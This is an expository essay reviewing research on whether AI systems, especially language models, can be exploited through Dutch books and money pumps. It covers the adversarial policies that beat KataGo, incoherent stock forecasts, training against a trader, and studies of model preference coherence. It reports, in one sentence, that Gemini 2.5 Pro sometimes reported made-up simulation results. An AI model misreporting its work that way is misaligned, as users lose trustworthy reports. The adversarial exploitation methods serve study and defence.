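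The knapsack problem is an example. Suppose every item weighs a whole number of kilograms and the limit is 500. An agent can take the items one at a time and record the greatest value it could pack for each total weight up to 500. With a hundred items, this takes about 50,000 steps and always finds the best packing. But the number of steps is proportional to the weight limit, so the method is useless if the weights have 300 digits.

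Most people who use an AI system have no reason to give it weights with 300 digits, but an exploiter does. He can list a thousand items with random weights of that length, each worth exactly what it weighs, then pick 500 at random and set the limit to their total weight. He knows a packing that uses the limit exactly, but no known method would let the agent find one in a reasonable time. Training on ordinary knapsack problems doesn't help, because the exploiter chose the list for its difficulty.

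Someone who offers the agent a better packing won't make much money, because a simple shortcut would fill almost all of the available weight and the agent would pay very little to swap. Approximation is a defence for the knapsack problem, since polynomial-time methods can get within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, of the best value. According to van Rooij and colleagues, such cases are the exception. For example, bets given evidence and bets on long lists of clauses can be hard to price even roughly.

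A choice can also be close to the best in value without resembling it. In the example with a limit of 265, the packing worth 367 contains five items, the best contains three, and they share only one. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, prove a theorem which implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within, say, three items of the best packing. If one could, we would quickly find the best by checking every packing that differs from the method's answer by at most three items. With a hundred items, there are only 166,751 of these. Anyone who treats an AI system as an approximate maximiser may therefore predict how much value it obtains but be wrong about which options it chooses.

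The same paper explains why developers can't fix a shortcut by correcting its mistakes one at a time. If a fast method for an NP-hard problem failed on only finitely many inputs, we could store the right answers to those in a table and check it first, which would give us a fast method that is always correct. So unless P = NP, every fast method fails on infinitely many inputs, even after any number of corrections. Combining a fixed number of shortcuts doesn't help either. If at least one of them found the best packing for each input, we could run them all and keep the most valuable result, which would again give us a fast method that is always correct.

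These failures may still be very rare at any given size. If a system chooses badly on one menu in a million, a customer who brings it random menus will hardly ever see a bad choice. But an exploiter who has found a bad menu can bring it every time until the system changes. He doesn't have to understand what is wrong. If the system answers questions for free, he can test it on problems he built around known answers and keep those it gets wrong.

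Go shows how well this kind of search can work. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available. These programs won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

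Training KataGo to resist the attack didn't remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on positions people had constructed to show the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and changing the network's design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original, which involves a group of stones that forms a ring.

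People can learn to see the danger in these positions, so the right move wasn't too hard to calculate. Incoherent preferences didn't cause KataGo's losses either, and a 97% chance of losing isn't a guaranteed loss. But Go should be an easy case for training, since the rules are fixed and KataGo learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. Its losses make it doubtful that training will give a system the limited protection Bales expects, which was supposed to be strongest when someone is trying to exploit the system.

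## Language models as forecasters

Testing a language model for Dutch books is much simpler than finding KataGo's weakness, which meant training new programs to beat it. A tester asks the model how likely several related events are, treats the answers as prices, and runs the linear program for the best Dutch book, without having to wait to see which events happen.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

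Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasts of share prices. They drew 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, a model was given the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name, and had to forecast the next day's return.

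Andrews and Sarkar sorted possible returns into four bins: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. An event is any combination of bins, such as "a small fall or a small rise". There are 16 combinations, or 14 without the one containing no bins, which can't happen, and the one containing all four, which must. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

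In one example, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and either of the two 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833. An arbitrageur can buy bets on the small fall and the small rise from the model for $0.7833 and sell it a bet on either for $0.8167. If the return is a small fall or a small rise, he collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise no bet pays. He keeps $0.0334 in every case. Across the three $1 stakes, the model's guaranteed loss is about 0.011 per unit stake.

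The average loss per unit stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster that priced an event and its opposite at $0.70 each would lose about as much as the Mistral model, because an exploiter could sell it both bets for $1.40 and pay back $1.

GPT-OSS-120B lost at least 0.001 per unit stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, so rounding can't explain a loss above 0.00005. Randomness doesn't explain much of the loss either. Andrews and Sarkar asked this model every question five times, and 95% of its answers were the same each time. Averaging the five answers made the forecasts only slightly more coherent.

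These losses are hypothetical, because nobody could trade at the models' prices. A real market maker would also charge a margin. One cent per dollar staked would have protected GPT-OSS-120B on most stock-days, but the Mistral model would have needed about 20 cents.

### Coherent forecasts and accurate ones

The more coherent models were also more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by coherence, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

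Arithmetic explains part of this correlation. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite 0.70 each, its squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whichever happens. Moving both forecasts to 0.50 would reduce the total to 0.50. A 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Dragonevskiy extends, implies that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones reduces the total squared error, whatever happens, by at least the square of the distance moved.

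The theorem implies that the Mistral model's Brier score was at least 0.003 worse than it had to be, which is small next to the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. Incoherence may have worsened the score by more, since 0.003 is a minimum, but the correlation probably also reflects general ability, because a model that is better at reading a column of numbers should be both more accurate and more coherent.

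In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar correlation for questions about news and politics. They tested models of that year, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten rules that each link a few forecasts. One rule is that the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of "A and B". Violations of this rule had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score across forecasters. Violations of some of the other rules were only weakly related to accuracy.

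Paleka and colleagues score a violation by what a trader could be sure of winning from Hanson's market maker, with b set to $1, if it started from the model's prices. For prices p on a claim and q on its denial, this is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A logarithmic measure of inconsistency gives about 0.010 for prices of 0.50 and 0.60 on a statement and its denial, and about 0.057 for prices of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs add up to 0.10 more or less than 1, so the guaranteed loss per unit stake is 0.05 in each case. The second pair scores higher because it gives the denial a probability of 0.01 when the other price implies 0.11, and that gap is much larger on a logarithmic scale than the gap between 0.50 and 0.60.

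Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, to compare forecasters before anyone knows the answers. This comparison works only if scores on the checks stay correlated with accuracy. The forecaster described in the section on pricing bets, which is certain of one arbitrary world, would pass every check even if its forecasts were wrong.

### An easy problem that models still get wrong

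Computational hardness can't explain the failures on share prices. To give all 14 events coherent probabilities, a model only has to choose a probability for each of the four bins, making sure they add up to 1, then add up those of the bins in each event. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns over up to four days, but four bins on each of four days make 256 possible outcomes, and a laptop could check forecasts over those almost instantly.

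The model doesn't need to have access to its other answers either. It could count how many of the 60 past returns fell into each bin and always give that share as its answer. The answers would then agree because every session would use the same counts.

The answers in the example above look like a failed attempt to do this. They equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model may have counted 24 small falls in one session and 23 small rises in another, then counted 49 returns in the two bins together instead of 47.

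Two other experiments by Andrews and Sarkar fit this explanation. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B the correct counts, its forecasts became more coherent. When they told it to count the returns itself, use the shares as starting estimates, and then apply its judgment, its forecasts became much less coherent. Miscounting would explain both results, although the model may also have adjusted its estimates differently for different events when it applied its judgment.

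Incoherence increased when the events were more closely connected. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about two stocks separately, then added 16 questions about combinations, such as a sharp fall in one and a small rise in the other. The guaranteed loss rose by 0.0024 on average. Because more questions give an exploiter more opportunities, they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In a linked set, for example, four questions combined a sharp fall in one stock with each of the four bins for the other, so the four answers had to add up to the probability of the sharp fall. The loss was about 0.001 higher for linked sets than for sets with more scattered combinations, and about 0.002 higher when the links were between days instead of stocks.

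Remarks with no bearing on the forecast also made the model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes raised the guaranteed loss, in some cases about tenfold. In one of the worst, the person claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If that note moves every answer towards 0.70, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will move towards a sum of 1.4, when they should sum to 1.

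### One conversation or many

Incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one message. The remaining loss was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two less closely related events together increased it. Andrews and Sarkar ran this test only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their fifteen models.

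Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and entertainment, such as how well critics will rate a film. They built 30 sets of related questions to test three requirements: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. When they asked each question in a new chat, they could usually make a Dutch book in over half of the cases. When they asked a whole set in one chat, they could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

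Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs to apply them to. The percentages are rough because they come from three models and ten sets for each requirement, but the drop was large for every model.

An exploiter would open a new chat for every bet. The obvious defence is to keep a record of past forecasts and show it to the model each time. Filbry and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that do scientific research. The model would then have to make each new forecast consistent with those on record, which takes a little addition for four bins but, for a long record of connected claims, is the NP-hard problem of extending credences to a new claim.

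### How training can give one claim two prices

In a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy argues that the way developers train language models encourages this kind of incoherence. Models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Suppose half the writers in the collection assert a claim and half deny it. 80% of those who assert it write formally, and 80% of those who deny it write casually.

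The text asserts the claim 80% of the time after a formal opening and 20% of the time after a casual one. So a model that predicts this text perfectly will price the claim at $0.80 when asked formally and $0.20 when asked casually. A trader can sell it a bet at the first price, buy the same bet back at the second, and keep $0.60 whether the claim is true or false. Each of the two bets has a $1 stake, so he makes 0.30 per unit staked. (Dragonevskiy's theorem gives 0.60, which seems to count only one of the bets.) More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this inconsistency, because it would contain the same pattern.

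Style is evidence about who is writing, so one could argue that the model is reasoning well when it uses it. Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence for predicting the text. But a person who asks a question chooses the style freely, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A model that also uses style to judge whether claims are true will contradict itself, even if each answer was the best prediction of the text.

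The argument covers only next-token training on such a collection. Developers then train their models to answer questions, which might remove the difference. To check this, Dragonevskiy tested four models that had this further training, with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The questions, in English and Russian, were about real facts, such as which of two rivers is longer, and about invented things.

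The planned test used groups of claims that were all in the same format. For every model, the median guaranteed loss was below 0.05, the threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. After this test failed, Dragonevskiy used the same data to compare a claim's price in an English true-or-false question with its price in a Russian yes-or-no question. The average loss per unit stake was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.02 for one with 3 billion weights, and 0.06 for the one with 7 billion. The argument predicts this, but the comparison was not planned, and the result could have other causes, such as small models being worse at Russian.

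Measurements like these are also easy to get wrong. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that begins the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers.

The model with 7 billion weights was almost perfectly coherent on capital cities. But on pairs such as a claim and its denial, its median loss was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum possible loss on such a pair is 0.50, which results from pricing both bets at $1 or both at $0.

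The same model's overall median loss was only 0.0001, but in almost every group of questions, at least nine out of ten of its answers were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. Some of these questions were about invented things, for which a reasonable answer would often be close to 0.50. A forecaster that is sure of everything will pass many consistency checks as long as its answers don't contradict each other. Larger models in this family may therefore have seemed more coherent partly because they were more overconfident. A 3-billion-weight model from another family didn't show this pattern, and was more confident about real facts than about invented ones.

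### Bets on a change of mind

A forecaster can have coherent prices on each of two days and still be open to a Dutch book that combines bets from both. Suppose its price today is $60 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains. It expects to read a weather report tomorrow that is equally likely to be good or bad, and it knows it will price the bet at $10 after a good report and $90 after a bad one. Its expected price for tomorrow is then $50, which doesn't match today's $60.

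Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, show how much a bookmaker can take from such a forecaster. Let D be the total variation distance between its current prediction and the average of its expected future predictions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any event. Here D is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The forecaster must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payments on the contracts it has sold. Under that condition, the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can be certain of taking is

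D / (1 + D).

For D = 0.10, that is 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1%. If the forecaster starts with $110, the bookmaker can take $10 in three trades:

1. Today he sells it the $100 bet on rain for $60.
2. Also today, he pays it $50 for a contract that will pay him whatever it charges for the rain bet tomorrow. The forecaster now has $100.
3. Tomorrow, he buys the rain bet back at the new price. After a bad report he pays $90, but the contract from the second trade pays him $90. After a good report, both amounts are $10.

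The rain bets cancel out, and the forecaster is left with $100 whatever the report says and whether or not it rains. If today's price had been $50, the bookmaker would have gained nothing.

Exact Bayesian updating always makes D zero, but it often takes too much computation, so people use approximations. Reason and colleagues tested Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for predicting a curve from a few of its points. They saved computation by summarising the data with a smaller set of points, and the fewer points they used, the less coherent the updates became. The exact method passed every test. In this case, saving computation made the forecaster exploitable, even though the exact calculation was feasible.

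Their experiments also included small neural networks and models for tabular data, but no language models. One of the tabular models, TabPFN, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight data sets. But on every classification data set, it was at least ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a cruder method that was usually less accurate. So the close relation that Andrews and Sarkar found between accuracy and coherence doesn't hold for every kind of model.

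Filbry and colleagues measured how well language models update. They invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, told the model all the relevant probabilities, and let it choose experiments to identify an unknown protein. For models that had to answer without first reasoning, the final probability of the right class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. When Gemma 4 31B could write out its reasoning, it matched the ideal agent.

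In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent's performance. The extra computation removed most of the errors, as expected for a laborious but tractable problem.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy also tried to remove incoherence through training, by penalizing the model for any profit that a trader could guarantee from its answers. If the model prices a claim at p and its denial at q, the guaranteed profit per unit stake is |p + q − 1|/2. If it prices the same claim at p in one format and p′ in another, the profit is |p − p′|/2.

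In a first experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the penalty almost eliminated the trader's profit on denials. But two of the four training runs went wrong. A model can also avoid the penalty by pricing everything at $0.50, or by giving extreme prices that agree with each other but not with the facts, and both failures occurred.

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy therefore added a term for claims whose truth was known. Training now aimed to minimise

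task loss + 0.3 × (trader's profit) + 0.5 × (p − t)²,

where the task loss measures errors on ordinary factual questions, and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The table compares the result with models trained on the task alone, and with models trained on the task and the last term but without the trader. The losses are per unit stake, on claims that weren't used in training.

| | Task only | Task and known truths | Task, known truths and trader |
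|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss on a claim and its denial | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average loss between two formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Only training against the trader reduced the loss between formats. The models trained this way also answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for those trained on the task alone, so becoming more coherent did not make them less accurate. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand.

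The improvement spread to some relations that the trader never used. The models became more consistent about chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C", but in the first experiment they were no more consistent about "A and B" than the original model. Dragonevskiy also tried a new Russian phrase for "not" on a model from another family. With the new phrase, the median loss was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the trader. With the phrase from training, it was practically zero, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

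The trader doesn't need a list of valid bets. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the list with a small neural network that had to tell four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit from four decoys that couldn't. Its only inputs were the prices and simple features of the wording. By the end of training, the network put about 75% of its money on the genuine sets, up from about half, and worked nearly as well as the exact trader.

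The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion weights. One of four runs fell to 51% on the factual questions, though this didn't happen in four later runs with adjusted settings. All the questions came from templates, so the experiments didn't test whether the training would help in ordinary conversation.

Training for accuracy may also make models more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for correct forecasts. The model then did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although nobody had trained it for consistency. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that language models violate the requirement that today's forecast match the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, and who reduced the violations with further training.

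### Penalties that need no right answers

Andrews proposes a general way to build such penalties. Developers usually need correct answers or human ratings to train a model, and they have neither for a forecast about 2035. They can instead use the guaranteed loss per unit stake as a penalty, because it can be computed from the forecasts alone. This loss suits training because it changes gradually as the forecasts change, so a small improvement in the model lowers the penalty slightly.

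Andrews applies the same idea to choices, using Afriat's theorem about shopping records. The shopper twice spent £5 when the other basket would have cost £4. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs at most some fraction e of what she spent, her record is consistent for any e up to 0.8, so her penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews prefers this to the money pump index, which can jump when a choice changes slightly. A third penalty covers investments that pay off in different states of the world. It is zero exactly when the choices fit one set of credences and one utility function with diminishing returns. He knows of no study that has applied the underlying test to language models.

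A zero penalty means that the best Dutch book against a set of forecasts wins nothing, so no other test of those forecasts can show that they are incoherent. Paleka and colleagues' ten rules don't give this guarantee, since forecasts can satisfy each rule separately and still be jointly incoherent.

The guarantee covers only the forecasts used in the calculation. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it. A model could have no penalty on 14 events in one session and still contradict itself when someone rewords one of the questions. Andrews suggests including several wordings in each test, and perhaps using a second model to look for questions that expose contradictions.

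The evidence is mixed on whether a model trained on some checks will pass others. Dragonevskiy's models improved on some relations they weren't trained on. Paleka and colleagues had less success with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that prompts the model with several related questions, then adjusts its forecast to remove any arbitrage among the answers, without retraining the model. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

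This is consistent with the theorem that coherent corrections reduce the total squared error, because the error on a single question can still rise. Suppose a forecaster gives A 0.80 and its denial 0.40, and a correction changes them to 0.70 and 0.30. If A happens, the total error falls from 0.20 to 0.18, but the error on A rises from 0.04 to 0.09. Dragonevskiy also found mixed results after moving an untrained model's prices to the nearest coherent ones. The share of claims the model got right rose from 53% to 61% when the correction reconciled claims with their denials, but fell from 50% to 47% when the correction reconciled two formats.

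The amount of computation the penalty requires limits how far developers can extend it. The linear program is easy to solve with four worlds or 256, but each additional unrelated claim doubles the number of worlds. A developer can choose training questions with few worlds, or check a few claims at a time, but an exploiter can use questions with more worlds or combine more claims.

If NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice, no training method can remove every Dutch book from a polynomial-size network whose prices also follow the evidence closely enough. This follows from the earlier argument about a source that vouches for a list of clauses, and it holds whatever penalty developers use. The lists that expose such a network would need many interlocking clauses, but a question about two bins is enough to exploit the models tested so far.

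## Whether language models have coherent preferences

A trader who knows only a model's forecasts can make a Dutch book against it, but he has to know its preferences to build a money pump. The simplest way to learn them is to repeatedly ask the model to choose between two options.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open-source and five proprietary language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer to be true. Because the order can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each description. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used a method that picks the pairs likely to be most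 informative instead of asking about them all.

They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies each time the model considers it, like a draw from a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have the same average, the model picks each half the time. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, it picks the better outcome 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that come closest to the observed choices. A good fit means that a single ranking, with some noise, accounts for the answers.

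The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity by picking groups of three outcomes at random and looking for cycles in each model's preferences. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups, because two of the eight ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. According to Andrews, the larger models' choices also mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility.

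Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. Larger models also chose more decisively and more often made the same choice when the order of the options was swapped, which the researchers treat as a sign of complete preferences. But a forced choice is weak evidence of completeness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences, like the one in Thornley's example of the violin and the photographs, would also have to pick an option. Revealing a gap would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the model then consistently chose it.

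### Improving one side of a choice

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made improvements of this kind to the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used, though their aim was to test coherence in general. They point out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of answers, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved A to B as well. If it instead prefers B to the improved A, and also prefers the improved A to A, its preferences form a cycle that a trader could exploit.

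Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each outcome in six versions, three weaker and three stronger than the original. For example, statements about a polluted river might range from the river being slightly less dirty to it being clean enough to drink from. People checked the resulting ladders of seven statements, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was an improvement. Of the 146 ladders, 100 were kept.

The researchers compared every statement on each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. This took 420,000 questions per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gave a series of seven win rates, which should never fall as the statements on the ladder get better. The table gives the share of each model's 3,000 series that passed.

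| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models did much better when they could reason before answering. Size mattered less, and the middle-sized model beat the largest one in both conditions. Andrews concludes from these results that whether coherent values emerge as models get larger "remains contested".

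A series can fail without a cycle. If the win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the model picked the better statement one time fewer out of twenty, and the series fails. But the model still usually prefers both versions to the fixed statement, so a trader can't exploit the drop. The test is also too easy in one respect, because a model that always picks the first option would choose each statement in exactly half the trials at every step and pass every series. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a trader could pump these models.

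The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in utility, so even a model with rough judgment can rank them correctly. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in utility, so small inconsistencies show up. An exploiter who chooses the offers can look for these close cases.

### One noisy ranking or several

Inconsistent answers could come from random variation around one ranking, as in Mazeika and colleagues' fits. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models compared pairs of items, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Every comparison appeared in four wordings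 and both orders.

Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Any single ranking obeys this rule if the noise is the same for every item. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke the rule by more than such a ranking could explain. They also did so when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

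In one example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues say that no single ranking with random noise can explain their results. This is a little too strong, because the noise might be larger for some items than for others, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 16. By the formula above, a model would pick x over y 92% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and x over z only 69% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the ranking is consistent. But unequal noise can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, a model picks one option over another more than half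 the time only if the first has the higher average utility, and three averages can't form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws each answer from one of several rankings. The model would then resemble Bales's company board, whose members each have a transitive ranking but whose majority votes form a cycle. They estimate how many rankings are needed to account for a model's answers, using a measure that equals 1 if all the answers come from one ranking and 3 if they come equally from three. On the runaway car, it was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 2.57 for human raters. On jokes, it was about 3 for Gemma 4 31B.

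The researchers suggest that models absorb incompatible values from the millions of people who wrote their training text. That may explain the results on moral dilemmas, but OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for city populations, a question of fact. Those rankings look more like different mistakes than different values. The method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four on simulated data, so the highest estimates are the least certain.

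An earlier study, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), found a similar pattern in ten Llama models. It compared two accounts of transitive choice that allow a model's answers to vary. In the first, the model picks the better option more than half the time. In the second, each answer follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change from one answer to the next. The second account fit the answers better in most cases. Only the chat and instruct versions, which developers had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, gave substantial evidence of intransitivity. Failures of transitivity were rare and occurred most often when the questions gave the chances of winning as percentages.

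### Choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices where the other party might more plausibly be a trader. They asked twelve models to choose between assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. One asset might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Which is better depends on how much risk one is willing to take, and they wanted to know how a model chooses when its instructions leave this open.

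A model had to answer with a single token, the unit in which language models produce text. A model scores every token in its vocabulary before producing one, and the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" depend only on the difference between their scores. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly, which showed how strongly a model favoured an option as well as which one it picked. For the other models, they estimated the strength of the preference from repeated answers.

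The scores from any one prompt are numbers, so the preferences they imply can't form a cycle. But each new prompt produces new scores, which may be inconsistent with the old ones. Buchanan and Foster therefore varied the prompts and measured how well each model met six conditions. The models met three of them almost perfectly. They preferred assets with a higher return and less risk, their preferences changed smoothly as the numbers changed, and their rankings were transitive.

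The models did worst on two conditions requiring that irrelevant features not affect their preferences. Moving an asset to another position on the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

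A trader can money-pump a model that is almost indifferent between two options if its preference depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose a model values two portfolios at £1,000 each, but favours whichever is listed first by £2. A trader can repeatedly offer to swap portfolios for a fee of £1, always listing his own first. After a hundred swaps, the model holds the portfolio it started with and has paid £100. If a researcher asked about both orders and averaged the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did, the model would appear perfectly indifferent, and its measured preferences would contain no cycle.

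In this case, the model can defend itself by evaluating each offer in both orders and refusing any swap that it wouldn't accept both times. This only doubles the computation, but it doesn't protect against influences that the model doesn't vary.

Wording also influences models' choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared risky choices by reasoning models and conversational models. The conversational models were significantly less rational. Their choices depended on the order of the gambles, the framing of the question, and whether they read a description of a gamble or a history of its results. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models split money equally with another player, but became more selfish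 when the prompt hid the social setting.

In 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. Its choices scored above 0.997 on average on Afriat's measure, where 1 is fully consistent, which was better than people did in similar experiments. But in a 2025 study by Wen, telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, but fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

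### Preferences as incentives

If a model behaved as if it maximised the utility function fitted to its answers, that function should also predict what the model does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with four kinds of outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or adopting a given policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

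They then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, the model wrote two entries, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without access to the outcomes at stake.

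Excluding ties, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models were capable of better work, because entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also did not ignore what the sponsor would fund, because when the sponsor's cause was harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

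*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave. On a set of reading questions, two of five models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On complex tasks that required the models to act as agents, preferences had no detectable effect.

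These results suggest that the fitted utilities are not goals that a model pursues in everything it does. A model may still value an outcome without working harder for it, since developers train models to do good work for anyone who asks. The results also don't show that a model is safe from money pumps, because a trader who offers a swap asks the model to choose between two things, which is much more like the questions that revealed the preferences than like writing an essay.

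### What a low cycle rate leaves open

Even a cycle rate below 1% can leave many cycles for a trader to exploit, and he needs only one. Suppose that exactly 1% of the groups of three in Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes are cycles. The list contains 500 × 499 × 498 / 6 = 20,708,500 such groups, so about 207,000 of them would be cycles. A trader who tried groups at random would find a cycle after about 100 attempts on average, or 300 questions.

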